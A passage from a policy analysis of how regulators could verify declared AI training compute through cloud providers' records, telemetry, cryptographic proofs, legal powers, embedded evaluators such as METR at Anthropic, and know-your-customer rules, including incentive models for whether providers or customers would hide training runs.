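| Independent evidence | False record it would expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor on a GPU | Training logged as inference or idle time, or never logged | Work on chips without a sensor |
| Fast power meter on a building or hall | A large training run logged as inference or idle time | A run that uses a small share of the power |
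| Fingerprints of network traffic | Inference that never took place; a model that left the site undeclared | A model that stays inside |
| Timing challenges | A busy chip logged as idle | What the chip was doing |
| Re-run training segments | A declaration with invented steps, or the wrong model size or number of tokens | A single false segment; undeclared runs |
| Chip purchases | Accelerators left out of the inventory | How anyone used the chips |
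| Invoices and payments | A rental with too few accelerators or hours | Training on a company's own hardware |
| Electricity bills | Many busy machines logged as idle or switched off | Training logged as inference |
| Staff testimony | A run that nobody logged, or a deliberate change to the log | The exact amount of compute |

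## Giving auditors access without exposing customer data

Most of these comparisons require the provider's own records, which also show what customers are building, how fast, and at what cost. Developers have good reason to keep that information from competitors, and a provider that leaks it will lose business. The auditor needs to determine reliably whether the declared compute is accurate while learning as little else as possible from the records.

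### What each record gives away

| Record | What it shows directly | What a competitor could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details and invoices | The customer's name, spending and number of accelerators | Its budget, and roughly how large a model it could train |
| Job accounting records | Start and end times, interruptions, user names, job labels | When a model will probably be ready and how smoothly training is going |
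| Stored job scripts | Settings and file locations | Model size, training method, sources of data |
| Average telemetry | Utilization over hours or days | How efficiently the customer trains, and its total compute |
| Detailed telemetry and power readings | The length and shape of each training step | Possibly the type and structure of the model |
| Network records | Size, timing and destination of transfers | Model size, and where the customer keeps its data |

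Records that seem harmless separately can reveal more in combination. Suppose a competitor learns that Northlake's run used 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP and that an 800-gigabyte file left the cluster on the last day. At two bytes per parameter, the file probably holds 400 billion parameters. Dividing the compute by 6 × 400 billion gives about 23 trillion training tokens, a number that appears in neither record and that Northlake may regard as a trade secret. (The trick fails for a mixture-of-experts model, where the file size doesn't show how many parameters are active.)

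Removing the customer's name offers limited protection. Few companies run jobs on 16,384 H100s, and anyone who follows the industry could guess which one started a job in March and released a model in the summer.

### Is telemetry "content-agnostic"?

An auditor could read telemetry freely if it were "content-agnostic", meaning that it showed how hard the chips worked but nothing about what they worked on. Heim and colleagues come close to treating it this way when they describe the information needed to classify a job and measure its compute as non-confidential. A power reading does not contain a customer's text or code, but security researchers have learned a good deal about neural networks from physical signals alone.

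In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor near a GPU's power cable while the GPU answered a single query. Each kind of layer in the network left a recognizable trace. They could infer the layers' order, type and width from the sequence of traces if they knew the input size and had first trained their software on other networks. Their sensor picks up much the same signal as Gargiulo and Kulp's coil, so the measurement that is hardest for an operator to falsify may also expose the customer's design.

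Built-in counters can also leak information. Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rendered Insecure* that a program sharing a GPU with a neural network could use the chip's performance counters to estimate the network's number of neurons. Nvidia responded by restricting the counters to administrators. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues recovered the parameters of small networks from the electromagnetic signals of the simple microcontrollers running them.

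None of these experiments involved a frontier model spread over thousands of chips, and they used much finer measurements than a reading every 30 seconds. Still, classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud data could distinguish ten types of AI model from ordinary monitoring data. Detailed telemetry therefore isn't "content-agnostic". The term is roughly right for long averages, since one utilization figure per job per day can't reveal the order of a network's layers.

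An auditor can estimate compute almost as well from averages, which the provider can calculate before sharing any data. Classifying workloads is harder because it depends on second-to-second patterns that averages remove. The provider could run the classifier itself and share only the label, but then the auditor has to trust the provider to run it honestly. Every access arrangement involves some trade-off between protecting customer data and relying on the provider's honesty.

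### From reported totals to cryptographic proofs

| Design | What the auditor learns | Whom the auditor has to trust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals reported by the provider | Each customer's total, or only the totals above a limit | The provider, for everything | Banks report large cash payments this way; proposed for compute |
| Pseudonymous job records | Size, timing and length of every job | The provider, for complete records and consistent codes | Researchers study published records of this kind; proposed for audits |
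| Supervised reading room | Almost everything, while on site | The provider, to show the real records | Governments inspect Microsoft's source code this way |
| Accounting-style audit | An audit firm sees the records; the regulator sees the firm's opinion | The audit firm | Routine for cloud security, not for compute |
| Auditor-written queries | Only the answers | The provider, to run the query unaltered | Medical research, not compute |
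| Confidential computing | Only the answers | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine | On sale for protecting customers' data; proposed for audits |
| Cryptographic proof | Only the answers | The provider for the records, but not for the calculation | Cryptocurrency exchanges; proposed for compute |

When the provider reports totals, it adds up each customer's hours, converts them to FLOP and sends the regulator the result. The regulator can't detect a mistake in the addition or a lie unless it can compare the totals with something else, such as the billed hours in Avellar and Grunewald's proposal.

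To supply pseudonymous records, the provider replaces each customer's name with a code, deletes user names, job labels and commands, and gives the auditor the rest. The auditor can then calculate compute totals itself and search for structuring. However, a provider that wanted to help a customer hide compute could give it two codes, and the auditor would not know to combine the usage recorded under them.

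A reading room lets an auditor inspect records without taking copies. The auditor visits the provider, works under staff supervision on a computer with no outside connection, and leaves with notes that both sides have checked. This suits a dispute over a single run, where the auditor may need to look at a job script or follow up an odd entry. However, the auditor will remember some of what they read and may later work for a competitor.

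In an accounting-style audit, an independent firm reads the records, traces a sample back to invoices and machines, and gives the regulator only its opinion. Cloud companies already commission such examinations of their security controls, which produce SOC 2 reports. But accountants' usual tolerance for error doesn't transfer well to compute. They often treat a misstatement as important once it reaches about 5% of profit. For a fleet of 100,000 H100s over 90 days, 5% of capacity is 10.8 million accelerator-hours, enough for two runs of 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilization. A regulator would therefore have to set the tolerance itself.

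Auditors can write queries to be run where the data is stored, instead of receiving the data themselves. OpenSAFELY, a system for research on English patients' medical records, works this way. Researchers write their analysis using dummy data, the system runs it where the real records are, and staff check the results before releasing them. A public log shows every analysis run.

Confidential computing removes the need to trust the provider with the query. The provider loads its encrypted records into a protected area of a processor, the auditor loads the program, and attestation lets each side confirm what is running. Only the answer leaves the protected area. After the *TEE.fail* attack, running this on a machine in the provider's own building would be unwise, because the suspected party has physical access there. A machine at a site that both sides control would be safer. Heim and colleagues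 hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove more detailed facts, such as which data they trained on or whether they ran a required evaluation. They say nobody can verify such facts today without direct access to the customer's code and data.

### One question through two designs

Suppose an auditor asks, "Did any customer exceed 10^25 FLOP this quarter?" A provider of H100s has four customers, with these invented figures for 90 days:

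| Owner | Accelerator-hours | Average utilization | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake | 35.9 million | 40% | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| A search company (two accounts) | 5.4 million | 30% | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| A drug company | 0.9 million | 35% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| A university | 0.05 million | 25% | 4.5 × 10^22 |

The estimates use the H100's 16-bit peak, which comes to 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. With an auditor-written query, the process would be:

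1. The provider gives the auditor a description of its database and some made-up entries to practice on.
2. The auditor writes a program that groups accounts by owner, estimates each owner's FLOP, and counts the owners above 10^25. The program also adds up all the hours.
3. The provider's staff check that the program returns nothing else, then run it on the real records.
4. The auditor receives two numbers: one owner above the limit, and 42.3 million accelerator-hours in total.

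The total matters because the auditor can compare it with the fleet's capacity. Grouping accounts by owner also matters, because a company's compute may be split between accounts. If the provider had no utilization figures, the auditor would have to use the theoretical ceiling, which is 9.6 × 10^24 for each of the search company's two accounts and 1.9 × 10^25 for both together.

The auditor doesn't learn Northlake's name, but repeated queries could reveal its total. By moving the limit up and down, the auditor could narrow a figure between 10^25 and 10^26 to within 1% in about eight queries. The agreement therefore has to restrict the number of queries as well as their content. The provider could still change the program or report zero. The auditor's main protection against this is the right to visit and rerun the same query.

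A cryptographic proof closes that gap:

1. Every night during the quarter, the provider lodges a hash commitment to its records.
2. At the end of the quarter, both sides agree on the program, which does the same sums as before.
3. The provider runs it and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that this program gave this answer on the committed records, without revealing them.
4. The auditor checks the proof on its own computer.

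The auditor receives the same two numbers, but now the provider can't alter the program or substitute other records. The provider could still have logged a false utilization figure or left out a job, because the proof guarantees only that the calculation was done correctly.

Proving a sum over job records is far easier than proving that someone trained a model correctly, because nobody has to repeat the training. At Meta's rate of 4 million jobs in eleven months, a quarterly sum would cover about 1.1 million jobs. Cryptocurrency exchanges have used similar proofs on a large scale. Since 2023, Binance has used zero-knowledge proofs to show that its reported total of customer balances includes every account and that no negative balance reduces it. A version for compute looks feasible with existing methods, but somebody would have to build it, and few regulators employ people who could find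 a flaw in it.

In both designs the answer is "yes", which means very little because Northlake may have declared its run, and a customer can also exceed 10^25 FLOP by answering users' questions. A better question would be how many customers exceeded the limit without a matching declaration. If Northlake has declared its run, the answer is zero, and the auditor has no reason to learn any names. Otherwise, the provider can ask the customer for an explanation before identifying it under an agreed procedure.

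Neither version catches a customer that splits its work among providers. Secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs, could help. Suppose three providers recorded 4 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the same customer. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the parts it holds. These sums add up to the customer's total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but no provider has seen another's figure. Employers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to measure pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. The providers would still need a common identifier for the customer.

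### What the law already allows

Cloud contracts usually require the provider to keep customers' code and data confidential, but let it use records about the service for billing and maintenance. They also normally permit disclosures required by law. A voluntary audit may therefore need each customer's consent, but an audit under a statute usually would not.

In the United States, the customer records a cloud company may share depend partly on whether the auditor is a government body. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company offering computing services to the public generally may not give a government body records about a customer without consent or legal process. This restriction doesn't apply to private recipients, so an independent firm could receive some records that an official couldn't simply ask for. Congress could create a reporting duty, but a rule giving inspectors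 instant access to job records could face the same challenge that succeeded in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers only data about people. Northlake's accelerator-hours are outside it, but the user name "rmorgan" in a job record is personal data. Replacing the name with a code may be enough for some recipients, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone from it. The simplest course is to delete user names, since auditors can estimate compute without them.

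Trade secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The timing or size of a training run could qualify. Trade secret status restricts what auditors may do with the information more than whether they can see it. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place rules that require disclosure to authorities, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and outside experts to keep what they receive confidential.

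The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has two main powers to demand information. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. Both articles concern the company that puts the model on the market, and neither mentions its cloud provider or entry to a data center. The Office could ask Northlake to obtain its provider's records for a declared run, but it can't make that request of a customer it doesn't know about.

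### Evaluators inside companies: the American bills

Several proposals in Congress would give outsiders access, but none was law in early December 2026. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a forthcoming bill that would set federal safety requirements for frontier AI, backed by civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.

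The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, require companies to set and follow limits on the inputs to model development. Evaluators enforcing a limit on compute, an obvious input, would probably need the records of accelerator use. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organizations instead of government staff. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes third-party audits in the June 2026 draft that FRONTIER grew out of, with civil penalties for companies that refuse them. According to LawAI, those audits would assess whether a company's efforts to reduce risk are adequate, which is a different question from whether its compute figure is right. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly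 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under a separate draft circulated by Anthropic, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and the companies could pay them, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

The broadest right to documents is in an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as proposed in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and architectural details on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. An auditor counting accelerator-hours doesn't need the weights but does need the cloud provider's job records, which the developer may not hold.

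All the proposals, as their sponsors and these reports describe them, give auditors access to the developer. Unless the final texts go further, an auditor would have no clear right to examine a cloud company's records of its other customers, and so couldn't rule out an undeclared training run. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has moved faster than Congress, setting frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

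### METR at Anthropic, and who controls redaction

The closest thing to a reading room for AI company records is the 2026 review at Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not auditing compute. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the internal data METR reviewed included training compute. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

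For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published findings, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

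Readers therefore have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. This is a real drawback because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one. Still, METR didn't simply defer to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

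Earlier redactions had caused less trouble. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) received a version of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, that included the five passages missing from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company's broad right to redact may do little harm until the best evidence is also commercially valuable, which would often be the case for records of a frontier training run.

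More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would narrow this right. The signatories ask companies to leave editorial control with the evaluators and to redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's stated reason would probably count as protecting intellectual property, so these limits alone might not have changed much. The signatories also call for time limits on redactions, which might have made a difference because information that would help a competitor this year may be harmless in two years.

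In a compute audit, the company should be able to propose redactions but not decide on them alone. The regulator should read the full version, and a court or another neutral body should settle disputes about what the public sees. The public version should always include the finding, the share of the fleet that the auditor examined, and any refusal of access. This is easier than in METR's case because a finding like "no undeclared customer exceeded 10^25 FLOP" reveals very little.

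A cloud provider would be requesting redactions of secrets that belong to its customers, so it could cite a customer's confidentiality to protect itself. METR didn't face this problem. The auditor should require the provider to say whose interest each redaction protects and, if it names a customer, check with that customer.

### Objections from providers and customers

Providers can reasonably fear that customers will leave for a competitor that nobody audits. A rule covering all large providers in a country would stop customers from avoiding audits by switching between them, but customers could still move to a provider abroad. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and that oversight could make American providers less attractive abroad, including to foreign governments. Foreign law can also restrict audits. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies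 to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government requests that conflict with EU law, so an American regulator might need an agreement with the EU before reading a job log stored in Ireland.

Some providers would also object that policing customers isn't their job. Heim and colleagues reply that airlines, banks and telephone companies already keep records for the authorities, and that compute providers have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Those duties concern customers' content, so they are arguably more intrusive than counting accelerator-hours.

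The burden on ordinary customers depends heavily on the threshold. Heim and colleagues expected oversight to affect only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At the invented price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization costs about $14 million. If auditors also examined jobs down to 1% of that limit, to catch large runs split into smaller ones, they would see jobs costing as little as $140,000. Many universities and small companies run jobs of that size. The privacy argument for a high threshold is therefore stronger than the scheme's supporters suggest, at least if a person reads individual records.

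Customers have a further worry when the provider is also a competitor. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out accelerators and build their own models. If an audit rule makes them collect more detailed telemetry than before, they can learn more about their rivals' work, whatever the auditor does with the data. The rule should therefore require no more detail than the audit uses, and should bar the provider's model developers from seeing the telemetry. Outsiders can't easily check either measure, so a customer with a lot to lose might reasonably prefer confidential computing or its own data center.

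Finally, a government could use the records for purposes other than auditing, such as favoring a national champion, and a central database would attract spies. Legislators can limit the permitted uses, but a later legislature can remove the limit. Queries and proofs protect better against both risks because the records stay with the provider and the government holds only the answers.

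## Whether the provider or the customer is the likelier evader

How much access an auditor needs depends partly on whom the auditor has reason to suspect. If customers do most of the hiding, a provider's records are good evidence against them. If providers do most of it, those records may be part of the deception, so the auditor has to rely on sensors, payment records and witnesses. Too few cases are public to settle the question by counting them, so most of the comparison rests on what each party can do, what it would gain, and how likely an auditor is to catch it.

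### Who trains on whose hardware

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because it disclosed many of its contracts in 2026 while preparing to go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. All three also invest in Anthropic and build their own models. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon caps its stake at 12%. The company holding the records of an Anthropic training run may therefore be Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor.

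Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 was for serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). An auditor therefore can't assume that a customer like Anthropic rents compute mainly to serve users. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and it would then hold more of the records of its own training.

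Public filings don't list all of a developer's providers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found 18 relationships. Only four were named on both sides. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Companies may properly leave smaller contracts out of a prospectus, but an auditor adding up a developer's compute needs every contract.

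Several other leading developers run much of their own hardware. Google trains on its own TPUs, Meta mainly uses its own data centers, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its own site in Memphis. OpenAI, by contrast, relied on Microsoft for years and in 2025 signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon as well. Owning and renting hardware are therefore both common among frontier developers, and Google both supplies compute to Anthropic and keeps the records of its own use.

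### What each party can do

| | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Its own programs; on bare machines, also the operating system and usually the scheduler | Allocation and billing records, and usually the building; on managed and internal clusters, also the scheduler and its logs |
| What it can't change | The provider's bills and allocation records | Records held by banks, customers, chip sellers and the electricity company |
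| Classes of tactic | False identity, disguise, splitting | Changed, deleted, missing or false records, as well as disguise |
| Main cost | Slower training | Little computing time, but employees may notice |

Rahman and Tajdari consider the hardware operator harder to monitor, at least in theory, because it controls all the software and can change when jobs run. A provider doesn't need to disguise training, as a customer would, because it can change what its own instruments record. Neither party can avoid the extra energy that training needs, but this helps an auditor only if someone measures it independently.

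The motive to hide a training run depends on the rule. The AI Act doesn't forbid runs above its threshold, so a developer that plans to sell in Europe gains little by hiding one, and the finished model would be public anyway. Hiding a run is more worthwhile if the run is illegal or the customer isn't allowed to use the chips at all. A provider that trains its own models has the same motives as any other developer. A provider that only rents out machines has no model of its own to hide, but it might still hide a run to protect a customer.

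The case for trusting providers is that they have more to lose. A cloud company has buildings, thousands of other customers and a reputation for accurate bills, whereas a shell company set up to rent chips can disappear after the run. Heim and colleagues propose that providers cut off some customers who break the rules, but add that authorities would have to regulate the providers too.

### When the provider has a reason to help

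A provider that depends on one customer may prefer not to ask questions. Anthropic's commitments show how large such a customer can be. But Sean reports that Anthropic owes the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. A customer with such a contract can't easily punish an honest provider by leaving at once, though it could still take its next contract elsewhere. A provider with its own models also has a commercial reason to report a competitor rather than cover for it.

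If provider and customer agree to hide a run together, the log and the invoice can match and carry both companies' signatures, yet still be false. Such a plan is vulnerable because many people know about it. Competition authorities break up cartels by offering lenient treatment to the first member that confesses, and a compute regulator could do the same.

Government pressure is harder to counter. A government that wants a secret training run can order a provider to cooperate, so the provider has no reason to fear a domestic fine and may face a penalty for refusing. An auditor can then infer very little from the provider's reputation and past honesty, and only a foreign inspector or an employee willing to speak is likely to expose the run.

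### Weighing the gain against the penalty

A simple model of the decision is:

value of hiding = gain − cost of hiding − (chance of detection × penalty)

Suppose Northlake, the customer, would gain $100 million by hiding its training run. The cheapest disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests would add about 15 million accelerator-hours, or $30 million at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour. The penalty would be $300 million, the AI Act's maximum for a developer with $10 billion in turnover. A provider that trains its own model would have the same gain and penalty but would need no disguise. A provider that helps a customer hide a run would gain only its profit on the rental, and its penalty would be mostly lost business. The probabilities are guesses.

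| Evader | Gain ($ million) | Cost of hiding | Chance of detection | Penalty | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer acting alone | 100 | 30 | 50% | 300 | −80 |
| Provider hiding its own run | 100 | 5 | 15% | 300 | +50 |
| Provider helping an ordinary customer | 20 | 5 | 20% | 300 | −45 |

Given these numbers, only the provider with its own model would hide a run, but several realistic changes would reverse the ranking.

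One is the size of the fine. The AI Act's maximum rises with turnover, so a provider with $50 billion in turnover would risk $1.5 billion. Hiding would be worth −$130 million to it, less than to the customer. All the largest cloud companies have far more turnover than that, so the maximum fine should deter them strongly if they expect regulators to impose it.

The answer also changes if the fine can't reach the customer. If Northlake were a shell company with only $10 million to lose, hiding would be worth $65 million to it, more than to the provider. Weak monitoring has a similar effect. A customer using bare machines from a provider that collects no telemetry doesn't need to disguise its workload. With a 10% chance of detection, hiding would be worth $70 million to the customer.

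The provider's choice also changes if the customer is important enough. Suppose refusing to help carries a 5% risk of losing a contract that would bring $2.5 billion in profit. Avoiding that risk is worth $125 million, which would raise the value of helping from −$45 million to $80 million.

The probabilities in the table assume an audit system that doesn't exist yet. Hardly anyone compares declarations with records today, so the chance of detection is probably low for both the provider and the customer, and the one with more to gain is more likely to evade.

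### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The most prominent recent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, its agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

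Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible "false declarations" about server purchases, according to the Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Officials suspected that Megaspeed's former chief executive had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but concluded that they had too little evidence of a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that verifiable evidence doesn't support the claims about it.

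The allegations are unproven, and they concern where chips went and who controlled the company, not how much training anyone did. But they show why the roles of provider and customer are hard to separate. Megaspeed is a customer of Nvidia and a provider to the firms that rent from it, so a false statement about ownership or destination could mislead both Nvidia and those firms. Investigations can also be slow. In this case, several consecutive 90-day training runs could have finished between the first American inquiry and November 2026.

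No regulator is publicly known to have penalized a cloud provider in these two years for failing to check who was renting its AI chips. That isn't strong evidence that providers behaved well, because American providers had few such duties until late 2026.

No official body is publicly known to have found that a developer misstated its training compute. The lack of cases is weak evidence that developers report accurately, because the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and other regulators rely on developers' own figures.

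The closest thing to a public dispute concerned the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported training its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 2.8 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. Critics argued in early 2025 that the advertised cost left out earlier research, which DeepSeek's own report had acknowledged, and that the company had more chips than it admitted. The reported figures are consistent with each other. The short formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak, a normal utilization. But a developer that invented one figure could choose the others to match, and no regulator is known to have compared the figures with the job records.

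### What banking suggests

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money was legally earned. No compute law in force makes splitting a training run an offense in itself, and legislators could usefully copy the banking rule.

Banks' own wrongdoing has often been a failure to monitor their customers. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. One money-laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 after its weak monitoring let drug traffickers launder money. By analogy, a provider renting out hardware may be more likely to ignore warning signs, or to employ someone who takes a bribe, than to rewrite its logs as company policy.

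The comparison with money fails in several ways, some of which make compute easier to police. Training usually gets slower when a developer spreads it over separate sites, whereas money is just as useful when split into small deposits. A frontier run also needs thousands of scarce chips, while almost anyone can open a bank account.

The banking analogy is weakest when a company trains on its own hardware. A bank transfer normally leaves a record at a second bank, and the money usually belongs to someone other than the bank. A company that trains on its own machines is in effect both the bank and the account holder, and it produces the records itself. Banking also gives no basis for estimating how likely evasion is, because regulators have decades of laundering cases to learn from but almost no cases of hidden training.

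### Checking who the customer is

The case for identity checks is strongest against shell companies. The checks make it easier to add up one customer's jobs and give the regulator somebody to fine. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed in 2023 that American providers adopt the kind of checks banks use. The scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would revise as training methods improved. Providers would verify identities, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

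Egan and Heim see an advantage in controlling cloud access over controlling hardware exports, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. They are more tentative about companies that use their own hardware, suggesting that it could be desirable for these companies to keep records too and that the question needs more research. This is a large gap, since checking a customer's identity doesn't help when the provider and the customer are the same company.

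The same two researchers addressed splitting in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department. They recommended collecting figures every six months on how much compute customers in each region rent below the threshold. A sudden rise could indicate splitting. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. Each provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere.

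American rules have moved toward identity checks, but mainly to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule listed helping certain foreign-owned firms train advanced models as a "red flag" for cloud companies, but the government never enforced it. Another Commerce rule, published in January 2026, allowed some chip exports to China on the condition that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access.

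Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is in another country. A firm that conceals its parent could therefore obtain these chips without a license.

Renting was a way around that restriction until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim rule that took effect immediately. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. Data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue.

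Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The rule therefore covers most renters of the nationality it targets that could train a model of that size.

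The rule also addresses evasion by providers. It counts linked data centers together, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. It covers later changes of use as well as the original sale. An exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but American export law counts deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge.

The rule concerns who owns the customer and does not check declarations of training compute. A domestic developer could train a model of any size without triggering it. The bureau is accepting comments until January 2027 and may change the details. ABC News reports that the House has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

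### Assigning blame by who reported

When an auditor finds a hidden run on rented hardware, the cloud provider and the customer may each claim that the other deceived them. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to settle this. A provider is likely to notice a violation on its machines before an outside inspector does, so a report from the provider is evidence against the customer, while failure to make a required report is evidence that the provider was complicit. They apply the same reasoning to governments, which should notice violations on their own territory.

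The strength of the inference depends on how often an honest provider would notice. Suppose that, before looking at the reports, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider hosting a hidden run is complicit. Honest providers detect and report 80% of such runs, and complicit ones report 5%. After silence, the chance of complicity is:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 35%

A 35% chance of guilt justifies an investigation but falls well short of proof. If honest providers reported 99% of hidden runs, the same silence would raise the chance to 91%. A report would lower it to less than 1% in either case. The 35% figure is more realistic for now because new disguises can often get past a classifier. A regulator should therefore check what the provider's records showed at the time before treating silence as proof of guilt.

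A reporting duty can also produce too many reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, partly because filing protects them from blame. A provider that reported every large customer would likewise protect itself while telling the regulator almost nothing. Requiring reasons and supporting records with each report would help. A deadline would also help, by preventing a provider from clearing itself by reporting a customer only after an inspector had arrived.

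A bill in Congress, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Companies would accept this more easily than a duty to report, and it might bring in useful tips. But it wouldn't support Baker and colleagues' inference, because a provider with no duty to report can stay silent for many innocent reasons.

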